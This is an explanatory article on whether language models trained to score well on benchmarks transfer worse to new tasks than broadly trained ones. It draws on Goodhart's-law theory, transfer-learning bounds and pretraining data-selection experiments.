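# Do AI models trained to score well on benchmarks transfer worse to new tasks than models trained broadly?

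## What is compared and how transfer is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. For example, GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems that users of 12 Python projects reported on GitHub, and a model earns a point for each repair that passes the project's tests. Companies that build language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish scores on tests like these with almost every release.

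Benchmark-targeted training uses data, rewards or settings that a developer chose because they raise the score on a particular benchmark. Broad training uses a wide mixture of data that nobody chose with that benchmark in mind. Both usually raise the score. It is an open question how much of the gain carries over to tasks that neither kind of training targeted, and whether benchmark-targeted training falls further behind as developers optimize harder for the benchmark.

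Customers use these scores to choose models, and forecasters extrapolate from them. For example, one of the best-known charts of AI progress, examined by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, plots the length of the software tasks that successive models can complete. Safety rules also rely on these scores, although *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) objects that benchmarks miss how models "perform for the test".

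### How a language model learns, and where a benchmark gets in

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, papers and code, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it predicts the next token slightly better. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way to make the model imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. When a program can do the grading, for example by checking a sum against a known answer or running tests on code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that this became a standard extra stage during 2025, and that its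 main effect was that models began to break problems into intermediate steps on their own. The model that a stage starts from is called its base model.

Benchmarks can influence training at any of these stages. Most companies publish too little to show where, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole making of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, including its data. Benchmark results influenced the data mixture as early as pretraining. The team trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different blends of sources and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a suite of benchmark questions. They used the results to estimate which blend would do best on average. When they switched to a suite that leaned towards maths or code, the procedure returned a blend that favoured the same subject.

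The next stage, midtraining, was shorter and used 100 billion tokens of selected material. For this stage, the team took the 7,500 practice problems that accompany a benchmark called MATH and generated 100 similar problems from each. Training data can also contain test items or their equivalents, which is called contamination. Ettinger and colleagues found whole test or validation sets in collections that other groups had published, and filtered them out. Once the data is fixed, benchmark scores can still determine which version of a model is kept. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried several learning rates and chose candidates from the resulting checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by their scores on the evaluation suite, with some informal questions as a further check.

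In reinforcement learning, benchmarks usually influence training through the choice of practice problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people "take inspiration from the evals", often without meaning to, because they want great scores at release and ask what training would help. He thought this might explain part of the disconnect between test scores and real-world performance. He is well placed to make this guess, but he offered no measurements to support it.

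Each of these routes can apply more or less optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process favours higher benchmark scores. The pressure increases with more training steps, more repetitions of the same data, a narrower data mixture or more candidates to choose from.

### Targeted and broad are ends of a scale

Models don't divide cleanly into those trained for benchmarks and those trained broadly, because the people who assemble broad mixtures of training data look at benchmark results too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, opens with the sentence "Every data selection method inherently has a target." One of its examples is DCLM-Baseline, the dataset it uses as a general-purpose baseline. DCLM-Baseline is a filtered crawl of the web, and its filter favours pages that resemble simple explanations from a Reddit forum and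 a set of instructions with answers. Its makers chose those two collections by testing candidates against benchmarks.

The narrowest kind of training uses the test items themselves. Training on imitations of those items, such as the MATH variants, is broader, and training on a mixture that a team has tuned on dozens of benchmarks at once is broader still. Probably no serious model is at the broad extreme, where its developers never consulted a benchmark score.

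Ettinger and colleagues kept four benchmarks out of the suite that guided their decisions and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release. One of the four is LBPP, a set of programming problems. Olmo 3's training mixture is therefore targeted with respect to MATH but broad with respect to LBPP, so describing a model as "broadly trained" is incomplete without naming the benchmark.

### How far a skill has to travel

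A benchmark that training did not target can still test a familiar kind of task. Olmo 3, for example, had trained on a lot of Python before it was tested on LBPP, a Python benchmark. A task family is a group of tasks that require the same kind of work in a similar format, such as word problems or repairing bugs in a repository. A task is out-of-distribution for a given training set if that set neither contained nor targeted the task's family.

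The nearest form of transfer is to new items from the same benchmark. Machine learning researchers traditionally draw training and test items from one pool, so many test items closely resemble training items. A model that fails even on new items from this pool has mostly memorised the training items. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that such a test is too easy for current models, and that evaluations should exclude test items that are too similar to any training example.

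A rewritten version of a benchmark tests slightly more distant transfer. GSM Symbolic, for example, takes problems from GSM8K and changes surface details such as names and numbers. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base models Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B score within 0.2 points of one another on GSM8K, at about 81, but score 56.2, 61.2 and 64.6 respectively on GSM Symbolic. Models with nearly equal scores on the original can therefore differ by eight points on a very similar test. This spread alone doesn't show that any of the models was trained to target GSM8K, since they also differ in size and many other ways.

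The next way to measure transfer is to test a model on a related benchmark, which has similar tasks but different authors and rules. *TRACE* (2026) used its new training method to train an agent (a model that acts through software tools) on a tool-use benchmark called τ²-Bench, then tested it on another, ToolSandBox, without further training. The agent did slightly better on ToolSandBox than one trained on τ²-Bench with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It got one more perfect score, and its average similarity to the right outcome was 0.052 higher. This is evidence against the idea that all targeted training merely fits a model to the test. But the comparison was between two targeted methods and didn't include a broadly trained agent.

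Out-of-distribution testing properly begins with a new task family. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that various groups had tuned to resolve GitHub issues like those in SWE-bench. They built three new tests from the code of Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. In these tests, models write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one. The team also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles with no repository. Leaving aside models that got the answer format wrong, they found no difference in transfer between LiveCodeBench and the Django tests, even though the Django tests share a codebase with the benchmark. This suggests that familiar code matters less for transfer than a familiar kind of task.

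Real work is the furthest from benchmarks. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well, so it is hard to write a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests using the judgements people already make of one another's work. Its early example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the students. Other tests of this kind would be whether a model can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Few training experiments measure such outcomes, so "transfer" in the research literature nearly always means transfer to another test.

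### Transfer, gap and ratio

Transfer is how much a given piece of training changes a model's score on out-of-distribution tasks. The transfer gap is the gain on the targeted benchmark minus transfer, with both measured from the same base model. The transfer ratio is transfer divided by the gain on the targeted benchmark.

Suppose a base model scores 50 on the benchmark and 40 on a new task family. The figures in the table are invented.

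| | Benchmark | New family | Benchmark gain | Transfer | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 40 | | | | |
| Narrow training | 70 | 44 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Broad training | 62 | 48 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Narrow training, more effective | 80 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

The broadly trained model transfers better than the narrowly trained one by every measure (second and third rows). The narrow model scores higher on the benchmark but lower on the new family, and the gap between its two scores is four times as wide. Each point it gained on the benchmark brought a fifth of a point elsewhere, compared with two thirds of a point for the broad model.

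The narrow model in the last row still has half the broad model's ratio, and its gap is the widest in the table. Yet it scores 50 on the new family, while the broad model scores 48, so it is the better choice for someone who needs that kind of work. The ratio is useful to a customer who sees only the benchmark score and wants to know how far to discount it. A study that reports only the ratio does not show which model is better at anything new.

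The gap equals the benchmark gain multiplied by one minus the ratio. If the broad model kept improving at the same rate until it had gained 24 points on the benchmark and 16 on new tasks, its gap would double from 4 to 8 points while its ratio stayed at 0.67.

Real figures can look much worse than the invented ones. Shibaev and colleagues report that R2EGym-32B-Agent scores 27.4 points above its base model on SWE-bench Verified. It gains 3.3 points at writing missing Django methods, for a gap of 24.1 and a ratio of 0.12. At repairing broken methods, which sounds closer to its training, it loses 6.7 points, for a gap of 34.1 and a ratio of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it appears, because the team ran each of its tests once, so small changes may be noise, and ran them without the agent software that such models are trained to use. The SWE-bench scores came from the developers'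 own reports.

Points on different benchmarks are also not equivalent. In a short trial run, the variants of MATH problems raised Ettinger and colleagues' model by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K, a ratio of 1.05. An older dataset, which its makers had evaluated on GSM8K, raised scores by 38.2 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH, a ratio of 0.27. GSM8K has easier problems, and a half-trained model probably gains points there faster whatever the data, so these ratios don't show that targeting MATH transfers four times as well. Ratios can be compared only when the benchmark and the outside task are the same for both models, as they are in the table.

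### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that benchmark-targeted training "doesn't generalise" may mean that the gap widens, that transfer is lower than broad training would have given, or that transfer turns negative. A study can establish one of these claims without settling the others.

The weakest of these claims is that the gap widens with optimisation pressure. A researcher can test it by scoring one model on both kinds of task throughout training. But by the algebra above, the gap grows whenever the benchmark gain grows and the ratio stays constant below one, so it can widen even while the model improves steadily on both kinds of task. A falling ratio would be more informative.

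Testing whether benchmark-focused training transfers worse than broad training requires two training runs from the same base model with the same budget. Ettinger and colleagues made such a comparison, running midtraining once on their balanced mixture and once on a mixture heavy in maths, code and reasoning, without the question-answering and instruction data. The skewed run scored higher in maths (60.8 against 57.3) and code (35.6 against 31.2), but lower on a group of question-answering and language tasks (65.9 against 73.1). The skew was towards whole domains, which is milder than targeting a single benchmark. Because the comparison includes no score for the model before midtraining, we cannot tell whether the skewed run made question answering worse or just improved it less than the balanced run did.

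Negative transfer means that training makes a model worse at an outside task than it was before. Measuring it requires the base model's own score, which Shibaev and colleagues have. Across seven tuned models and four outside tests, the score fell in 18 of 28 cases and rose in ten. They don't have a broadly trained model from the same base, so their results leave open whether the same training effort spent on a broad mixture would have done better. That seems likely, but testing it would take a second experiment.

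### What a benchmark score is good for

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has spent years studying why benchmarks didn't fail long ago, even though Goodhart's law suggests they should have. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as a critic who thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", and who also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

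*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks. For nearly a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a test of image classification, reusing the same public test data in a way that statistics textbooks forbid. Even so, models that ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on other image collections. The order held even on ImageNot, which researchers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, although the scores themselves did not carry over. This is strong evidence that competing on a benchmark can produce methods that are useful elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how well a trained model transfers to new tasks, because the researchers trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNot, whereas a language model usually has to handle a new task with its existing weights.

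Sceptics point to language models in particular. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, describes the apparent gains as an unknown mixture of real ability, hidden contamination and "benchmaxxing", which it defines as "nailing a small set of static examples instead of generalisation". OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes its explanation that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Shibaev and colleagues write that a higher score may come from skill that carries over to other tasks, skill at this one kind of task, adaptation to the test's format, contamination or a combination of these, and that they know of no standard way to tell which. They accept that benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones. Their criticism concerns models with similar scores and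 models tuned for the test, which is where buyers most need help.

A middle position is that the difficulty lies in choosing what to optimize for. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hardt worries that a worse language model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before ranking them. That would remove much of the advantage of prior preparation, but the ranking would describe models after extra training, and most customers use them without it.

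## Theory of when a higher score brings wider ability

The usual form of Goodhart's law leaves out how a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. This matters because some mechanisms preserve much of the gain in ability, while others eliminate it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a benchmark score is a noisy measure of ability. The score also reflects things such as luck and familiarity with the question format, so anyone who picks the top scorer is partly picking for those. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It considers regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to deal with, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount the score accordingly.

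Extremal Goodhart, a variant that is harder to anticipate, occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Similarly, a maths benchmark might track mathematical ability among models that score between 20 and 60, but that is little evidence that it still does so for a model trained to score 95.

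Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal or changes how the two are connected. If a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skill, their marks on two tests may rise while the correlation between the tests falls. In the extreme case, the teacher alters the marks. Contamination of a model's training data with benchmark questions comes close to this.

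Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Developers who know that customers choose models by benchmark scores have a similar incentive to focus on raising those scores, even if other improvements would help customers more.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

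The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer trains several candidate models and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of a transferable part, which also helps on out-of-distribution tasks, and a specific part, which helps only on this benchmark. Across candidates, the two parts follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation one. The developer sees only the sum. Zero is the average candidate, so transfer here means improvement over a candidate chosen at random.

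The sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the best of 100 draws the figure is 2.51, and for the best of 1,000 it is 3.24. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score. Since both parts of the sum have the same spread, each contributes half of that score on average.

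| Candidates | Winner's score | Transfer | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The gap and transfer both roughly double between the top and bottom rows. The best of 1,000 candidates also does better on new tasks than the best of 10, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

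The ratio is one half because the two parts have equal spreads. When the parts are independent and normally distributed, the share of the gain that transfers is the variance of the transferable part divided by the total variance. If the specific part had three times the standard deviation of the transferable part, only a tenth of the gain would transfer.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the calculation to cases where the two parts are correlated. If the transferable part has variance a, the specific part has variance b and their covariance is c, the share that transfers approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) under strong selection. This share is always positive when the transferable part has the larger variance, as they assume. Otherwise it can be negative. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point on the benchmark comes with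 a loss of a quarter of a point elsewhere. That would require candidates that are good at the test to be markedly worse at other things.

Selection also makes the score less useful for ranking the candidates that remain. In the example with equal spreads, the correlation between score and transferable ability is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.38 among the top tenth and 0.30 among the top hundredth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, because ability keeps rising even as the score becomes less informative about it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal errors the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. Shibaev and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks cannot separate models with similar scores could therefore be right even if optimizing for the benchmark still makes models better.

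### When a few candidates have an exploit

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns. The part of a score that is specific to the benchmark might be heavy-tailed if a few candidates had seen the answers or found a flaw in the scoring program.

Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an exploit worth 20 points, and everything else is as before. The chance that at least one candidate has it is 1% with 10 candidates, about 10% with 100, and about 63% with 1,000. Expected transfer is now 1.1 with 10 candidates, 1.6 with 100, and 1.0 with 1,000. On average, the winner of the largest search scores about 15, by far the highest of the three, but is less able than the winner of the smallest search, because a model that wins through the exploit is usually close to average otherwise.

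Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They treat a reward as true value plus an independent error, and accept only candidates whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. It grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit. They find a similar divide in reinforcement learning with a penalty for behaving differently from the starting model, so the result isn't limited to selecting from a pool of candidates.

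Even a high correlation may not protect against this. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from this line of work that whether optimisation helps depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

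Heavy-tailed error alone can reduce transfer to zero but cannot make it negative. If ability and error are independent, a candidate with more transferable ability always has at least as good a chance of scoring above any given threshold. Negative transfer therefore requires the two to be dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least able candidates tend to have the largest errors, and selection drives ability down to its minimum. Dependence can also weaken transfer without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is right on average at every level of ability but noisy only for middling candidates. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to middling candidates, so stricter selection stops finding better ones.

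It is unclear which of these cases describes real benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 model outputs with a reward model, which is trained to predict human approval and is used as a scorer in reinforcement learning. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. Other researchers had still measured over-optimisation against such scorers, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this. A benchmark that stops at 100% can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but a model that has memorised the answers can reach 100% from any starting ability, much like the 20-point exploit. Heavy-tailed behaviour seems most likely where test items have leaked or the scoring program has a flaw that models can exploit.

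### When abilities compete

In the selection example, the specific part of the score uses up no resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when everything the designers value draws on a limited resource and the objective leaves some of it out. Its example is a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

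The same arithmetic can describe a model with four abilities and a benchmark that covers only maths and coding. The starting values here are invented.

| | Maths + coding (benchmark) | History + writing (omitted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 2, 2, 6.8, 6.8 | 4 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Halfway: 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| End: 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Total ability rises at first, because the model started out lopsided and maths and coding were easy to improve. Past the halfway point, each further gain in maths and coding is smaller than the loss it causes in the omitted abilities. Transfer, which counts only the omitted abilities, is negative from the start, even while total ability is rising.

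Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which total utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, every extreme change must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any optimisation method, as long as it runs to the end.

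That proviso and the assumption that capacity is scarce are both strong. The loss disappears if the optimiser holds the omitted attributes constant, which developers can try to approximate by mixing older data into new training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an objective containing only the attributes that currently matter most gives real gains near the starting point, if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. People can then revise the objective before the optimiser moves too far from that point. A large network may have room to learn maths without forgetting history, but a training budget is more obviously limited, since every token of maths takes the place of a token of something else. Ettinger and colleagues' maths-heavy mixture fits that kind of competition, though it may only have held back gains in other subjects, which is milder than the loss in the table.

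### What the distance between tasks implies

None of these models describes how the benchmark differs from the new task. The standard result on that comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier that learns in one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. An example is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now serves a new user. With high probability,

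target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the domain it was trained on. For a benchmark, this corresponds to the share of questions the model gets wrong.

Divergence measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ in ways that classifiers of the kind in use can detect. It is twice the largest change, between source and target, in how often any two such classifiers disagree. Estimating it requires examples from both domains but not their correct answers. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and the harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence.

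The sampling term accounts for measuring the divergence on a limited number of examples, and it shrinks as that number grows. Finally, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of this kind could achieve on both domains. If λ is large, the domains need different rules, and nobody should expect a classifier trained on only one to do well on the other.

Suppose source error is 5%, divergence is 0.4, the sampling term is 1% and λ is 4%. The target error is then at most 30%, though it could be 3%. Doubling the divergence to 0.8 would raise the limit to 50%, even if every classifier made the same mistakes as before. So when a benchmark is very unlike the new task, the theorem can't guarantee good transfer, but it doesn't show that transfer is poor.

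The bound is also of limited use for comparing targeted and broad training. With the benchmark as the source, the only term that depends on the individual model is its benchmark error, so two models with the same score get the same limit regardless of their training. The bound can favour broad training if the source is the whole training mixture, because a wider mixture may be closer to the new task. Even then, the model with the higher limit could make fewer errors on the new task.

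Some critics of benchmarks claim more than the mathematics supports. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) correctly argues that a static benchmark is a sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score cannot show that a model will perform well when the distribution shifts. But this doesn't mean the model will perform badly. The same is true of an impossibility result that Zhao (2026) presents in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If a new task includes inputs that training never covered, two possible worlds can agree on all the training data but require opposite answers on the new inputs, so no learner can guarantee success in both. Real tasks are less arbitrary than this, since arithmetic and grammar work the same way in most of them.

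Zhao also describes a toy model that gives a more concrete reason to expect a gap. Each example has a core feature, which always determines the right answer, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with that answer in, say, 95% of training examples. A network may rely on the shortcut because it is easier to learn. If agreement drops to 5% on a new task, the network's accuracy also drops from 95% to 5%. Training on several sources in which the agreement varies would make the network more likely to use the core feature. Broad training therefore helps only if the agreement varies across its sources, however many there are.

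### Why variety can help more than volume

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) considers a learner that can sample tasks from an environment of related tasks. It proves that, under certain restrictions, a set of candidate solutions that works well on enough sampled tasks will also work well for learning new tasks from the same environment. The guarantee covers only that environment, so it gives some reason to expect that practising many kinds of word problem will help with a new word problem, but no reason to expect that it will help with repairing software.

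Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, look inside the solutions. In their model, every task uses the same representation, meaning a set of features computed from the input, and adds a small task-specific rule on top. The learner first works out the representation from t training tasks with n examples each. It then keeps the representation and learns the rule for a new task from m fresh examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its excess error on the new task is at most

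(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)) + √(C(F) / m)

C(H) is the complexity of the representation, and C(F) is the complexity of a task-specific rule. The symbol ν (nu) stands for task diversity, or how well the training tasks cover the features that new tasks might need. Suppose there are ten features and the training tasks use only three. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes a correct version of the other seven from a wrong one, so training on them doesn't help with a new task that depends on those seven. In that case ν is zero, and more data on the same tasks won't change that. When ν is small but above zero, more data does help, but a tenth of the diversity requires a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee.

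Good coverage can greatly reduce the data needed for a new task. In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' applications, the amount needed depends on the number of shared features instead of the number of raw inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10 shared features, the new task needs about a hundredth as many examples as it would if learned from the raw inputs.

The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to diversity. A hundred rewordings of one maths problem may all use the same three features, while a targeted mixture built around a few dozen dissimilar benchmarks could cover nearly every feature. In this theory, targeted training transfers badly only to the extent that it is narrow.

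The assumptions don't fit language models very well. They require that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs, that the learner can express the true representation, and that it gets fresh examples of the new task. People mostly use language models on new tasks without further training, with at most a few examples in the prompt. The result is another upper limit on error, so low diversity removes the guarantee of transfer but doesn't show that transfer will fail.

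### The case for a small gap

The opposing argument starts from the selection example. If most of what raises a score is a general factor that also raises other scores, the transferable part of the score varies more than the specific part. If its standard deviation is three times as large, it accounts for nine tenths of the gain. Stronger selection would still widen the gap between the score and wider ability, but hardly enough to matter.

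Comparisons of released models find a common factor in benchmark scores, but this doesn't settle whether training a model to raise one score will improve its other abilities. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant of Goodhart's law explains why. Two measures can move together because they share a cause, and become unrelated once that cause is held fixed. For example, larger models with more pretraining tend to be better at both maths and history. Fine-tuning a given model on maths doesn't change its size or pretraining, so there may be little reason to expect its history to improve.

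A second argument is that training on a sufficiently hard and varied benchmark favors ability over tricks. Training tends to produce whatever raises the score most easily. If a thousand questions would each need a different trick, learning to reason may be easier than learning all the tricks.

Small experiments that Zhao reviews give this some support. Networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, can first memorise their training examples and only much later start to get unseen sums right. They tend to memorise when there is little data and weak regularisation (pressure to keep the solution simple), and to learn the rule when there is more data and suitable regularisation. But the unseen sums belong to the same task family as the training sums, so the experiments don't show whether the rule helps with other kinds of problem.

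The argument also depends more on variety than on difficulty. Harder questions take more work to solve honestly, but memorising 500 answers takes about the same work however hard the questions are. If the answers to a fixed set of very hard questions leak, cheating therefore has a larger advantage over solving them. New questions, unfamiliar formats and careful scoring make tricks harder to use. The case for a small gap is strongest for benchmarks with those features, and weak for an old public test with one kind of question.

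### Where the predictions differ

Nearly all of these accounts predict a widening gap. They differ more in what happens to transfer itself, and in which remedy should work.

| Account | Transfer as pressure rises | Transfer ratio | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with normal noise | Keeps rising, more and more slowly | Constant | A less noisy benchmark |
| Rare exploits | Rises, then falls back towards zero | Falls towards zero | Closing the exploit |
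| Competing abilities | Falls below zero | Negative | More capacity, or training that protects other abilities |
| Narrow training tasks | Levels off | Falls | More varied tasks |
| Strong common factor | Rises along with the score | High and steady | None needed |

The shape of the curve won't always be enough to identify the cause of poor transfer. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026) tests methods that automatically improve the software around an AI agent. Its premise is that a method that overfits should show strong gains on the tasks it was tuned on but weak or negative transfer to new tasks, and it reports that pattern for a method called GEPA. Weak transfer could come from exploits or narrow tasks, and negative transfer from abilities competing for the model's capacity or from some other dependence between score and ability. Changing one thing at a time would help separate these causes.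 If narrow tasks are the cause, doubling the variety of training tasks should improve transfer more than doubling their number. If abilities are competing for capacity, a larger model given the same training should lose less.

The accounts also lead to different predictions about two models that start from the same base and reach the same benchmark score, one through targeted training and the other through broad training. If a common factor drives the score, the two should do about equally well on a new task family. If narrow tasks, exploits or competing abilities matter, the broadly trained model should do better, and its lead should be larger when their shared score is higher.

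## Pretraining experiments that select data to match benchmarks

Pretraining allows an unusually well-controlled comparison between targeted and broad training, because researchers can train several models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens, and change only the data. This is expensive, and few groups have done it at a useful size. The closest existing test is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, an Apple study that selects data using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

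### How BETR chooses documents

BETR takes practice questions from the benchmarks a developer wants a model to do well on and searches a large pool of crawled web pages for ones that resemble them. To measure resemblance, it uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The Apple team embedded each benchmark example separately, with the question, answer and any explanation joined into one text. They also embedded 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.

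For each benchmark example, they ranked the sampled documents by similarity. Each document's score was its best rank for any example. A page on bicycle repair could score well by closely matching one question about practical know-how, even if it was unlike everything else in the benchmarks. Scoring by best rank worked better than rewarding pages moderately similar to many examples (62.2 against 58.2 on average across the targeted benchmarks).

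Comparing billions of documents with thousands of examples would take too much compute, so the team trained a small, fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample. They ran it over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

The team used two pools of data, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. DCLM-RefinedWeb is a lightly cleaned crawl of 24 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are text that a language model rephrased. The target benchmarks were split into two sets, Core and Noncore. Core has ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), PIQA (practical common sense) and TriviaQA. Noncore has 39 others, including GSM8K, reading comprehension tests, logic puzzles and questions from law school admission tests. The sets don't overlap, so each can serve as an outside test for data selected to match the other.

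Memorised answers probably don't explain the results. For Core, the team drew examples from the benchmarks' training sets where these existed, and removed DCLM-RefinedWeb passages that overlapped with test questions. Skipping that removal changed the Core average by only 0.2 points, and using the test questions themselves to select data changed it by 0.1. The team did not clean Nemotron-CC this way, because matching strings of words can't detect rephrased questions.

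### The gain on the targeted benchmarks

The team trained over 500 models with compute budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). They fitted curves to the results to estimate how much compute each dataset needed to reach a given Core score. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, Core-targeted data needed 1.8 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline, the study's general-purpose baseline. On Nemotron-CC, it needed 2.5 times less than data chosen by the DCLM-Baseline method and 2.8 times less than the pool's high-quality subset. In both pools, it needed 4.7 times less than unfiltered data.

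Selection helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On Nemotron-CC, the saving over unfiltered data was 10.4-fold for ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions) but only 1.8-fold for WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The team suggests that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. For example, the web may have many pages about photosynthesis but hardly any devoted to pronouns.

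### Scores outside the target

The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on both sets to see how targeting Core affected other abilities.

| Pool | Training data | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| | DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| | Noncore-targeted | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| | Core-targeted | 66.5 | 44.2 |
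| Nemotron-CC | Unfiltered | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| | High-quality subset | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| | DCLM-Baseline method | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| | Noncore-targeted | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| | Core-targeted | 67.5 | 48.5 |

Core-targeted data ranks first on Core in both pools and third on Noncore. The team presents this reversal as an example of Goodhart's law. It is the most direct evidence so far that targeted pretraining transfers worse than a broader alternative.

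However, the two datasets that beat it on Noncore both have some advantage there. The team selected the Noncore-targeted data using all the available Noncore examples, without setting test questions aside. DCLM-Baseline has a weaker connection to Noncore. Its makers tested candidate filters against benchmarks, and they assembled the evaluation suite that Noncore comes from.

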